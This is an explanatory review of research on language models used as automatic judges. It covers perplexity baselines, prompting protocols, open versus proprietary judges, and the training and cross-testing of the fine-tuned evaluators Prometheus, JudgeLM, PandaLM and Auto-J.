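If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens of a response, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the model's training data tends to have low perplexity. The calculation doesn't use the grading criteria or scale, so perplexity can't measure how well a model follows a grading prompt. The comparison includes no perplexity figures for GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

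Mistral's perplexity matched the human scores better than any of its prompted verdicts did. For Llama 3 70B, perplexity did about as well as the vaguest prompt. Across the models, perplexity had a 0.43 correlation with human scores for fluency, compared with 0.31 for each of the three prompts. For readability, perplexity reached 0.73 and no prompt exceeded 0.34. Murugadoss and colleagues report averages of 0.51 for perplexity and 0.44 for prompting across all the criteria about how a text is written and presented.

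One result makes perplexity's advantage look larger than it probably is. For harmlessness, perplexity had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with the human scores. The paper suggests that safety training may explain this, but a perfect correlation is hard to believe unless the sample was tiny. (With only two texts, every correlation is either 1 or −1.) Leaving harmlessness out of the seven criteria in this group lowers perplexity's average correlation from 0.55 to 0.47, slightly above the three prompts, which then average between 0.42 and 0.45.

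This suggests that judges seem to follow the criteria partly because they tend to give fluent, familiar text high scores. Well-written texts also tend to be coherent and relevant, so a judge that always scored fluency would agree fairly well with people on many other criteria. The comparison does not prove that judges work this way, because two measures can match human scores equally well for different reasons. Favoring fluent text also cannot explain all of the agreement with human scores. When the criterion was whether a reply in a conversation used the facts supplied, Llama 3 70B's perplexity had a correlation of only 0.08 with human scores, while its prompted scores had a correlation of about 0.30.

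The preference does most harm when a fluent text is wrong. When judges graded the logical correctness of solutions, GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with those of human graders, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. Only GPT-4 Turbo gave bad solutions low scores, while the other judges mostly rated them very good. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a judge needs to be able to solve a problem to grade it. A judge that can't find the error will give a high score even if it follows the rubric carefully. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, whereas the test with the unhelpful answers could, because Llama 2 had already shown that it could identify the helpful answer.

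### The model matters more than the prompting method

A better procedure might correct judges that neglect their criteria. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by combining 25 open models with 15 prompting methods, or protocols. The simplest protocol asked for a verdict directly. Others had the judge write a reference answer first, compare several qualities one by one, or play several people debating the verdict. The test data were LLMBar's two sets, 200 comparisons from MT-bench, and 411 pairs of summaries written to specific requirements.

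Averaged over all 15 protocols, the models' accuracy ranged from 50.3% for Gemma 2B to 84.2% for Llama 3.1 405B. Averaged over all the models, accuracy ranged only from 60.8% to 67.9% across protocols. The best protocol, which had the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them, scored only 1.7 points higher than the simplest one, at 67.9% against 66.2%. The models also ranked in almost the same order under the simplest protocol as they did over all 15, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.983.

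Some models gained more than these averages. On the adversarial set, the best protocol for Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy by 18.5 points, from 50.9% to 69.4%. Weaker models tended to gain more. But Liu and colleagues picked the best protocol for each model after seeing the results, so these gains somewhat overstate what a user could expect when choosing a protocol in advance.

Some elaborate protocols made judges neglect the request more often. Assessing several qualities in separate steps raised average accuracy on the natural set from 74.7% to 77.1%, but lowered it on the adversarial set from 53.5% to 42.3%. One likely reason is that the answer that ignores the request often has better tone and more detail, so assessing each quality in turn gives a judge more reasons to choose it.

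Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, also found that rewording prompts, adding examples or asking for reasoning brought no systematic improvement. They tested 11 models on over 70,000 items from 20 datasets, covering subjects from grammar and translation to medical safety. On datasets with scores, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the open model Mixtral 8x22B and 0.43 for both the open Llama 3.1 70B and the proprietary Gemini 1.5. On datasets with categories, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.28 with human labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

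No model was best at everything. Mixtral 8x22B's scores for news summaries correlated more closely with human scores than GPT-4o's did (0.54 versus 0.35), but on LLMBar's adversarial set its kappa was 0.20, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4o. A judge's performance on one criterion is therefore weak evidence of its performance on another.

### Licence, size, training and date

"Open" describes a model's licence, not how the model works, so it can't directly explain why a judge neglects its criteria. Liu and colleagues ran 38 models, including proprietary ones, with the simplest protocol, so their results can be used to compare licence with other differences between models. The table gives the accuracy of ten of these models, both averaged over the four tests and on LLMBar's adversarial set alone.

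| Judge | Licence | Four tests | Adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Proprietary | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 84.5% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Proprietary | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 79.6% | 72.7% |
| Tulu 2 70B | Open | 70.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 67.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Proprietary | 63.8% | 36.4% |
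| Llama 2 70B | Open | 62.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Proprietary | 62.6% | 42.9% |

Two proprietary models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, did worse than guessing on the adversarial pairs, as did Llama 2 70B. The best open model came within about a point of GPT-4o across the four tests.

The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have the same developer and kind of licence. They were released a year apart, during which training data and methods changed, and adversarial accuracy rose by almost 47 points. Comparing Llama 2 with Tulu 2 70B isolates the effect of instruction tuning, because the Allen Institute for AI made Tulu 2 70B by tuning the same base model that underlies Llama 2's chat version. Tulu 2 70B scored 58.0% on the adversarial set, compared with 32.4% for Llama 2, which suggests that much of Llama 2's poor result came from its instruction tuning. However,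 the smaller Tulu 2 models were hardly better than Llama 2 models of the same size over the four tests, so different tuning was not enough on its own.

Larger models did better in the Llama 3.1 family, but most of the gain came from the step from 8 to 70 billion parameters, which added 16 points over the four tests. The step from 70 to 405 billion added fewer than two. In the Llama 2 family, the larger models did worse on the adversarial pairs. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 49.5%, and the 70-billion version 32.4%. The small model was close to guessing on easier pairs too, so its higher score on the adversarial pairs reflects near-random answers rather than better judgment.

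In 2023 the label was still a useful warning. GPT-4's June 2023 version and Llama 2 70B, which date from about the same time, were 21 points apart over the four tests. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to that gap. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's results show that being proprietary did not make a model a good judge.

### Open judges in 2026

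Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the general gap between open and proprietary models as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the best open model's current score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The gap may be wider on unfamiliar material. *How far behind are open models?* estimates the lag across 17 benchmarks at roughly four to six months on those with public data and eight to ten months on those with private data.

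These figures measure general ability, not judging. Liu and colleagues found a strong link between model and accuracy, so the best open judges are probably also only months behind, but this is an inference. It also applies only to the largest open models, and someone who runs a small one to save money may face a much wider gap.

Direct comparisons from 2026 do not show proprietary judges consistently ahead of open ones, although some of them use older models. On the Brazilian essays in Sunkavalli's study, the open and proprietary judges all had similar correlations with human scores. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models from 2024 apply human-written rubrics to four datasets. They concluded that proprietary models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones such as Llama, but their figures are more mixed. With no examples in the prompt, the average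 rank correlation with human scores was 0.53 for the open Qwen2.5-72B, 0.50 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for the open Mixtral 8x22B, 0.39 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.35 for the proprietary GPT-4o-mini. Adding examples put GPT-4o narrowly ahead of Qwen.

The subject of the text affected agreement with human scores more than the model's licence did. All five models' scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 to 0.82 for replies in everyday conversation, but at no more than 0.30 for summaries of biomedical papers. Siro and colleagues found that the models gave more weight to fluency and surface coherence than to factual correctness when judging such material.

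## Prometheus: an open model trained to score from 1 to 5

The small open models of 2023 had trouble returning readable scores and sticking to the criterion. In *Prometheus*, Kim and colleagues tried to fix both problems by fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat, Meta's open chat model. The resulting evaluator, also called Prometheus, came in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It scores one response at a time from 1 to 5 on a criterion that the user writes. One of the paper's examples is whether a response is formal enough to send to a boss.

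### How GPT-4 wrote the training data

Training required judgments on a wide range of criteria, and the researchers had GPT-4 write them. They started with 50 rubrics of their own, each describing all five scores. They then gave GPT-4 four of these at a time, chosen at random, and it proposed a new rubric and paraphrased it. Ten rounds of this produced 1,000 rubrics. For each one, GPT-4 wrote 20 tasks that depended on the quality being scored, along with a reference answer for each task, making 20,000 tasks in total.

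In the last step, the researchers gave GPT-4 a score and asked it to write a response that would deserve it, rather than asking it to score an existing response. GPT-4 also wrote feedback explaining the score. Doing this for all five scores on every task produced 100,000 responses with feedback, 20,000 for each score. The even split matters because an evaluator trained mostly on 4s could do well by guessing 4. Each response was also supposed to have as many sentences as the model answer, so that the evaluator would not learn to reward length. Kim and colleagues named the dataset the Feedback Collection.

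The score in each example is therefore the one GPT-4 wrote the response to earn, not a grade assigned afterwards. When GPT-4 graded test responses it had written this way, its grades correlated with the intended scores at only about 0.74.

### One example, step by step

Each example has four inputs: the task, the response, the rubric and a reference answer that deserves a 5. It has two outputs, the feedback and the score. The item below comes from the test set, which the researchers built the same way as the training data.

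| Input | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it. |
| Response | An explanation that calls photosynthesis a "biochemical reaction", uses chemical formulas and mentions chloroplasts. |
| Rubric | Can a non-expert understand the response? A 1 means that jargon makes it incomprehensible, a 3 that it is fairly clear but still challenging, and a 5 that it is completely clear. |
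| Reference answer | An explanation that compares plants to chefs, leaves to solar panels and roots to straws. |

GPT-4 wrote this response to deserve a 3. It also wrote about a hundred words of feedback, objecting to the technical terms and ending with "So the overall score is 3." The example has the kind of slips found in model-written data. GPT-4 praised the response for analogies it doesn't contain, and made the response only about half as long as the reference answer.

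In every prompt, the four inputs are surrounded by the same instructions, which tell the judge to write feedback based strictly on the rubric, then a whole number from 1 to 5, and nothing else. The correct output is the feedback, the marker "[RESULT]" and the score, in that order. The marker lets a program find the score. Kim and colleagues also found it important for preventing degeneration, in which a model's output breaks down.

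Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the correct output. If the model gives the final "3" a probability of 0.4, that token adds 0.92 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces this to 0.11. Most of the loss comes from the feedback, because it has far more tokens than the score. Prompt tokens don't count toward the loss, and the evaluator did worse when the researchers included them.

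On the photosynthesis item, the trained Prometheus also wrote feedback and a score of 3, correctly noting that the response lacked analogies. Kim and colleagues could extract its scores by searching for the marker alone. For the untrained Llama-2-Chat, they had to write extra rules to catch variants such as "Score: 4 out of 5", but its scores were still hard to extract. Worked examples in the prompt might have helped, but the prompts were already too long.

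### Agreement with human graders

Nine paid annotators scored responses to 45 items, each with its own rubric. Kim and colleagues report that Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with the human scores, compared with 0.882 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

With 45 items, Prometheus's lead over GPT-4 is too small to distinguish from chance. If the items are independent, a 95% confidence interval for Prometheus's correlation runs from about 0.82 to 0.94. Its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo is much too large to be chance.

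The annotators also compared feedback from two of the judges. This feedback included the judges' scores and appeared lower on the same page. Annotators were told to answer the questions in order, but anyone who looked ahead might have copied a judge's score, which would raise that judge's correlation. The effect was probably small, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores appeared in the same way and its correlation stayed low. Annotators preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being too general and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical.

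The 45 items included no mathematics or code, areas in which the researchers concede that GPT-4 was still hard to beat. In one example from their paper, a program was supposed to count how often a certain word appears in a file, but it overwrote that word as it read and so counted every word. GPT-4 spotted the error and gave the program a 3, while Prometheus called it correct and well documented and gave it a 5.

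### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

The larger tests used GPT-4's scores as the standard instead of human scores. Two were in-domain, each with 1,000 new tasks. One reused the training rubrics, and the other used 50 new rubrics. The remaining tests used responses from real chatbots to the 80 questions in Vicuna Bench, the 80 in MT-bench, and 200 from FLASK, which has 12 broad criteria. The table shows Pearson correlations with GPT-4's scores.

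| Judge | In-domain, training rubrics | In-domain, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT-bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0.441 | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.336 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 | 0.293 | 0.367 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.861 | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.636 | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
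| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

Fine-tuning raised the 13-billion-parameter model's in-domain correlations by more than 0.4, to well above those of Llama-2-Chat 70B. On the three other tests, the fine-tuned model still beat Llama-2-Chat 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its correlations were only about 0.47.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Prometheus's in-domain win over GPT-4 is less impressive than it looks. They call it natural for a model to win on data so similar to its training set. They add that GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because the standard was the score it had aimed for when writing each response, not a grade it had given. On the other three tests the standard was GPT-4's own grades, so the last row mostly shows how closely GPT-4's grades match when it grades the same responses again.

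The researchers suggest that Prometheus did worse on the unfamiliar tests because their questions are short, while the training tasks are long and detailed. The spread of scores may also have played a part. Suppose a judge's score is the standard score plus a random error. With *V* for the variance of the standard scores and *E* for the variance of the error:

r = √( V / (V + E) )

Scores spread evenly from 1 to 5 have a variance of 2, so a judge whose errors have a variance of 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.86, about what Prometheus achieved in-domain. If real chatbots' responses mostly earned similar scores, with a variance of 0.5, the same errors would lower the correlation to 0.65. Scores in the full FLASK dataset do cluster heavily at 5. The in-domain correlations may therefore make Prometheus look better than the other tests do, even if its judgment was no worse on those tests.

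The team also trained Llama-2-Chat 13B on 30,000 FLASK judgments that used only FLASK's 12 criteria. This model beat Prometheus on FLASK, with a correlation of 0.517, but barely improved on the original Llama-2-Chat on the Prometheus in-domain tests. Each evaluator did best on tests that resembled its training data. Even the unfamiliar tests used the Prometheus prompt and five-point scale, unlike the tests that came with other fine-tuned evaluators.

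In a further experiment, Prometheus judged pairs of responses without a reference answer. It scored the two responses separately, repeating this until the scores differed, and the higher score counted as its choice. On 221 pairs that tested for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the 13-billion-parameter version matched the human preference 79.2% of the time. Its base model matched 73.8% of the time, or about 12 fewer pairs, and GPT-4 matched 88.7% of the time.

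### What each part of the data contributed

Kim and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter version several times, leaving out one part of the data each time, to find out which parts mattered. The table again shows correlations with GPT-4's scores.

| Training data | In-domain, training rubrics | In-domain, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
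| No feedback, only a score | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer hurt performance most on every test. The researchers explain that a judge without one has to solve the task itself. On in-domain tests, the evaluator may also have learned to measure how far each response fell short of the reference, because GPT-4 saw the reference while writing the responses and had to make each one worse by a set amount. This shortcut would be less useful on Vicuna Bench, where other models wrote the responses, and the loss there was smaller, at 0.11 compared with 0.22 in-domain.

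Reference answers also help newer judges that have had no such training. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave a version of the Prometheus prompt to five general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and the open DeepSeek-V3. When the prompt included a reference answer that deserved a 5, the models' agreement with human scores was consistently at or near its highest. Reference answers that deserved less than 5 were riskier, because several models tended to give the response the same score as the reference.

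The table shows that the rubric mattered surprisingly little for familiar criteria, where an evaluator trained without any rubrics lost only 0.023 in correlation. GPT-4 had written each task to suit its rubric, so a judge can infer much of what to look for from the task alone. The loss was 0.102 both with new rubrics and on Vicuna Bench. The high in-domain correlations are therefore weak evidence that Prometheus follows the criterion in its prompt.

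Changing the base model mattered less. Starting from plain Llama 2, which has no instruction tuning, lowered the in-domain correlations by 0.02 to 0.03. Starting from Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 specialised in programming, lowered them by 0.04 and 0.09 but slightly raised the correlation on Vicuna Bench.

### What varied in training and what never did

The training prompts were diverse in some respects and identical in others.

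| Part of the example | Across the 100,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Task | 20,000 versions |
| Response | 100,000 versions |
| Criterion and descriptions of the five scores | 1,000 versions |
| Reference answer | 20,000 versions, but always present and always worth 5 |
| Rating scale | Always whole numbers from 1 to 5 |
| Output form | Always feedback, then the marker, then the score |
| Number of responses to judge | Always one |

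Only the successor added examples with two responses to compare, and the model card for *prometheus 7b v2.0* gives their number as 200,000. The original's model card comes from KAIST AI, a research group at a South Korean university. It instructs users to fill in the same template and then wrap it in Llama 2's standard conversation format, and warns that omitting this wrapper "might lead to unexpected behaviors".

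### Why the loss says nothing about other scales

The contents of that table have a consequence that follows from the loss alone. Let *c* be the text that is the same in every training prompt, including the sentence about the scale, and let *v* be everything that varies. For an output with tokens y₁ to yₙ:

loss = −[ log p(y₁ | c, v) + log p(y₂ | c, v, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | c, v, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

Training lowers the average of this quantity over the 100,000 examples. Let *c′* be the same fixed text with "1 and 10" in place of "1 and 5". No term in the average contains *c′*. Two evaluators could therefore behave identically on every training prompt but differ when the prompt contains *c′*, with one scoring out of 10 and the other still scoring out of 5. Their losses would be equal, so minimizing the loss would not favor either evaluator.

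An evaluator that ignores the criterion will sometimes give the wrong feedback or score, which raises the loss. The loss does not rise if it ignores a sentence that never changes.

How a judge behaves on a new scale therefore depends on what the base model could already do and how much training disturbed that ability. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how training can disturb it. Suppose the log-odds that a judge scores out of 5 rather than out of 10 are a + bz, where *z* is 1 if the prompt asks for a score out of 5 and 0 if it asks for one out of 10. Before training, a = −2 and b = 4, so the log-odds are 2 on a five-point prompt and −2 on a ten-point prompt. The judge therefore uses the requested scale 88% of the time in both cases.

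Every training prompt asks for a five-point scale (z = 1), so the loss depends only on the sum a + b, and each training step changes both weights by the same amount. Suppose training raises the sum from 2 to 6, leaving a = 0 and b = 6. The judge now almost always scores out of 5 on a five-point prompt. But on a ten-point prompt, the log-odds of scoring out of 5 have also risen, from −2 to 0, so the judge uses the wrong scale half the time.

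Training need not cause this damage. If *z* is −1 instead of 0 for a ten-point prompt, then a = 0 and b = 2 describe the same judge before training. The same training raises the weights to 2 and 4, so the log-odds on a ten-point prompt are 2 − 4 = −2, as they were before training. The judge's behavior on the new scale depends on how its weights represent the sentence about the scale, and the loss does not determine that representation.

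### The same effect in two puzzle games

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens in practice in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using puzzles instead of judging. They fine-tuned two open models, one Qwen and one Llama, to play Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets. Every training prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts renamed the moves, using names such as the numbers 1 to 4, and stated what each one meant.

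The Qwen model solved 98% of the puzzles with the familiar names and the Llama model 92%, but neither solved any with new names. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompts but accepted answers that used the old ones, the success rates rose to 93% and 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. Early in training they had mostly used the new names when asked to, but they lost this ability as training went on.

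Varying the names during training largely solved the problem. Each example used four random words for the moves. After this training, the models solved between 84% and 92% of the puzzles with names they had never seen. A penalty for moving too far from the original weights helped less and somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary puzzles.

The damage was sometimes partial. In a card game, the jack, queen and king counted as 10 in every training prompt. When the prompt changed their value to 5 or 7, the Llama model's success rate fell from 71% to zero, but the Qwen model still solved about a quarter of the hands, down from 61%. Training on written-out reasoning helped. Success with the new card values rose to at least 90%, though with renamed Sokoban moves it ranged from 21% to 80%.

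Prometheus also writes text before its answer, but this text is feedback on the response and doesn't have to mention the scale. Its training prompts were much more varied than the puzzle prompts, which might have preserved more of its general ability to follow instructions. The puzzle results show that the predicted effect can be severe, but they don't show how severe it was in Prometheus.

### What this predicts for Prometheus

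If the argument is right, we should expect Prometheus to adapt to a new criterion, because it was trained on 1,000 criteria, but not to adapt reliably to a new scale.

Even the first half of this prediction needs a qualification, because the Feedback Collection pairs each response with only one rubric. Prometheus was never trained on examples where the same response earns, say, a 5 for accuracy and a 2 for clarity. Learning to predict the scores therefore depended less on the criterion than the number of rubrics suggests, which is consistent with the small drop in performance when the researchers removed the rubrics.

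In an independent test, Hu and colleagues damaged one quality of a text at a time and found Prometheus "basically failing to differentiate between various aspects". It did worse than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On news summaries, its scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with human scores across four criteria, compared with 0.52 for GPT-3.5. However, most of the prompts defined the criterion without describing the five scores, and Prometheus had always had those descriptions in training. Hu and colleagues also did not test Llama-2-Chat without the fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning reduced or increased the confusion.

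The second half, about the scale, is still only a prediction, because Kim and colleagues used scores from 1 to 5 in every test. Testing it would require both Prometheus and Llama-2-Chat to grade the same responses on two scales. The comparison with Llama-2-Chat is necessary because a new scale can affect the scores of a judge with no evaluator training. When Li and colleagues replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A, GPT-4o changed 18% of its scores on one test and the small open model Qwen3-8B changed 31%, although their correlations with human scores hardly changed. If Prometheus did worse on a new scale, only the loss beyond Llama-2-Chat's could be attributed to fine-tuning.

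## Four fine-tuned evaluators tried on one another's tests

Prometheus's developers had it give only scores from 1 to 5. Huang and colleagues tried other kinds of verdict. They ran Prometheus and three other open evaluators from 2023, JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J, on one another's tests. The first version of their study appeared in 2024, and the final version, from 2025, compares more models but leaves out a remedy that the first proposed. In both versions, they conclude that fine-tuning on a single task turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier", which sorts familiar inputs into fixed categories and has lost its general ability to follow instructions.

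### JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, trained the open chatbot Vicuna to compare two answers. JudgeLM scores both answers before explaining the scores, so users can save time by stopping it before the explanation. On JudgeLM's test, Vicuna-13B without this training failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of the questions, while the fine-tuned versions never failed.

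In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, which had no instruction tuning. They used verdicts from GPT-3.5 and discarded every pair on which its verdict changed when the responses swapped places.

Auto-J has the smallest training set but covers two formats. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the judgments and kept its comparisons of two responses only if they matched an existing human preference. Huang and colleagues list the labels simply as human. GPT-4 worked from 332 criteria written for 58 kinds of task, but Auto-J's training prompts did not include them. Early versions given the criteria in the prompt often just paraphrased them.

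| Evaluator | Base model | Training judgments | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | Vicuna 7B, 13B or 33B | 100,000 pairs, by GPT-4 | Two scores from 1 to 10, then an explanation |
| PandaLM | LLaMA 7B (later also a 70B version) | 300,000 pairs, by GPT-3.5 | "1", "2" or "Tie", then a reason and a model answer |
| Auto-J | Llama-2-Chat 13B | 3,436 pairs and 960 single responses, by GPT-4 | A critique, then a choice (for pairs) or a rating from 1 to 10 |
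| Prometheus | Llama-2-Chat 7B or 13B | 100,000 single responses, by GPT-4 | Feedback, then a score from 1 to 5 |

### A change of test and a change of format

Huang and colleagues used the released evaluators and changed their prompts as little as each new test allowed. The first three columns below give the share of pairs on which the judge matched the label. People labelled PandaLM's and Auto-J's pairs, and GPT-4 labelled JudgeLM's. The last two columns give Pearson correlations on two of Prometheus's tests. Huang and colleagues count the test with the training rubrics as in-domain and the test with new rubrics as out-of-domain.

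| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | Prometheus, training rubrics | Prometheus, new rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 | 0.384 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 | 0.386 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 | 0.591 |
| Prometheus 13B, both answers in one prompt | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each answer separately | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | – | – |
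| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.636 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 | 0.743 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 79.2% | 76.0% | 57.0% | 0.734 | 0.741 |

According to Huang and colleagues, all four evaluators did best on the kind of test they were trained for. That is broadly right, although on PandaLM's own test, Auto-J beat PandaLM and JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM.

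Percentages in different columns aren't comparable because some tests are harder. For example, ties make up 27% of Auto-J's pairs but 11% of PandaLM's. The gap to GPT-4 on the same test is a fairer measure. JudgeLM was 2 points behind GPT-4 on its own pairs, 8 behind on PandaLM's and 12 behind on Auto-J's. Auto-J was 3 points behind on its own pairs, 4 on PandaLM's and 6 on JudgeLM's. On other evaluators' pairs, the gap therefore grew moderately for JudgeLM and only slightly for Auto-J.

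Prometheus's performance collapsed when the number of responses in its prompt changed. For the pairwise tests, the researchers put two responses in one prompt and asked for two scores. The results matched the labels on 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs, fewer than the third that a random choice between "first", "second" and "tie" would get right. When Prometheus scored each response in its own prompt and a program compared the scores, the figure rose to 54.2%. On Auto-J's pairs it rose from 16.2% to 47.8%, which is better than JudgeLM, PandaLM and GPT-3.5. Prometheus could evidently distinguish better responses from worse ones, but not when both were in the same prompt.

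Huang and colleagues don't report how many of these outputs lacked a usable pair of scores, but results below chance on all three tests suggest that many did. The prompts, printed in full in the paper's first version, also contained no reference answer, whereas Prometheus had always been given one in training. This second difference may account for some of the remaining gap.

JudgeLM and PandaLM had the opposite problem on Prometheus's tests, where they had to score a single response and their correlations were only about 0.4. Zhu and colleagues do present single-answer grading as one of JudgeLM's abilities, but their method still gives the model two answers. They put a reference answer first, give it full marks, and have JudgeLM score the second. They show an example of this but report no accuracy for it.

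In another test of a changed format, the 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM ranked three answers in a single prompt, and its rankings matched its own pairwise verdicts 93.5% of the time. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, but it shows that a change in the number of answers need not make a judge fail.

### JudgeLM's developers had found a smaller version of the problem

Zhu and colleagues had already noticed that JudgeLM depended on the form of its training prompts. They trained one 7-billion-parameter version on 3,500 examples without reference answers and another on 3,500 with them, then tested each version on both kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each matched GPT-4's verdict.

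| Training prompts | Tested without references | Tested with references |
|---|---|---|
| Without references | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| With references | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| A mixture | 76.9% | 80.4% |

The version trained without reference answers did worse when it was given one, even though a reference should make judging easier. It also became more likely to favor whichever answer came first. The version trained with references dropped from 80.2% to 75.7% without them, and its verdicts changed more often when the order of the answers was swapped. Part of that drop was to be expected, since the task was harder.

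Training on a mix of the two kinds of prompt solved the problem, and the resulting model did slightly better than either model trained on only one kind. The base model, training method and test questions were the same throughout, so this small experiment isolates the effect of the training prompts better than the cross-tests do. The result also agrees with the puzzle experiments of Lin and colleagues, in which varying the names of the moves during training let models handle new names.

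### Longer conversations and polished wrong answers

All four evaluators were trained on single-turn exchanges. On MT-bench, which has two-turn conversations, they matched the label between 48.7% (JudgeLM) and 55.2% (PandaLM) of the time, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. Prometheus's prompt for this test referred to a reference answer that gets a 5, but the template didn't include one.

Zhu and colleagues had reported, again relying on examples, that JudgeLM could still discuss its verdicts with a user over several turns. This is a different skill from judging other people's conversations.

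Huang and colleagues also tested the four evaluators on LLMBar, which pairs an answer that follows the request with one that doesn't but often looks better. On the natural set, the evaluators chose correctly in 53% to 70% of cases, compared with 93.5% for GPT-4. On the four parts of the adversarial set, the four evaluators' accuracy ranged from 16.5% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%.

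The researchers take this as a bias towards superficial quality. That is plausible for JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J, but doubtful for Prometheus, which judged LLMBar with the same two-answer prompt that had failed on the other pairwise tests. Its 53% on the natural set may reflect trouble with the format more than this bias.

The results also don't show that fine-tuning caused the bias, because Llama 2 70B, which had no evaluator training, also chose the wrong answer on most adversarial pairs. The first version of the study included a small classifier based on DeBERTa, a model built for reading text rather than writing it. The classifier beat all four evaluators on every adversarial part, though it still scored below 50% on three of them. Huang and colleagues suggested that learning to write fluent text might make a model prefer fluent text. The final version omits both the result and the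 suggestion.

### Prompts that named a single quality

An evaluator that follows its evaluation instruction should change its verdicts when the prompt names the quality to judge. Huang and colleagues tested this on HaluEval (made-up facts in answers, summaries and dialogue), ToxicChat (toxic messages) and SALAD-Bench (picking the safer of two responses). They ran Auto-J and Prometheus once with the original prompt and once with a prompt adapted to the quality. The table gives accuracy.

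| Judge and prompt | HaluEval, answers | HaluEval, summaries | HaluEval, dialogue | ToxicChat | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, adapted | 58.3% | 53.1% | 63.1% | 87.4% | 86.9% |
| Auto-J, original | 59.6% | 53.5% | 64.5% | 87.7% | 71.8% |
| Prometheus 7B, adapted | 47.9% | 44.5% | 51.0% | 77.1% | – |
| Prometheus 7B, original | 48.9% | 46.6% | 53.4% | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-4, adapted | 72.5% | 72.0% | 84.5% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

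In eight of the nine comparisons, the adapted prompt made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that both evaluators had "lost the general instruction-understanding ability". But in the ninth comparison, the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy on SALAD-Bench by 15 points.

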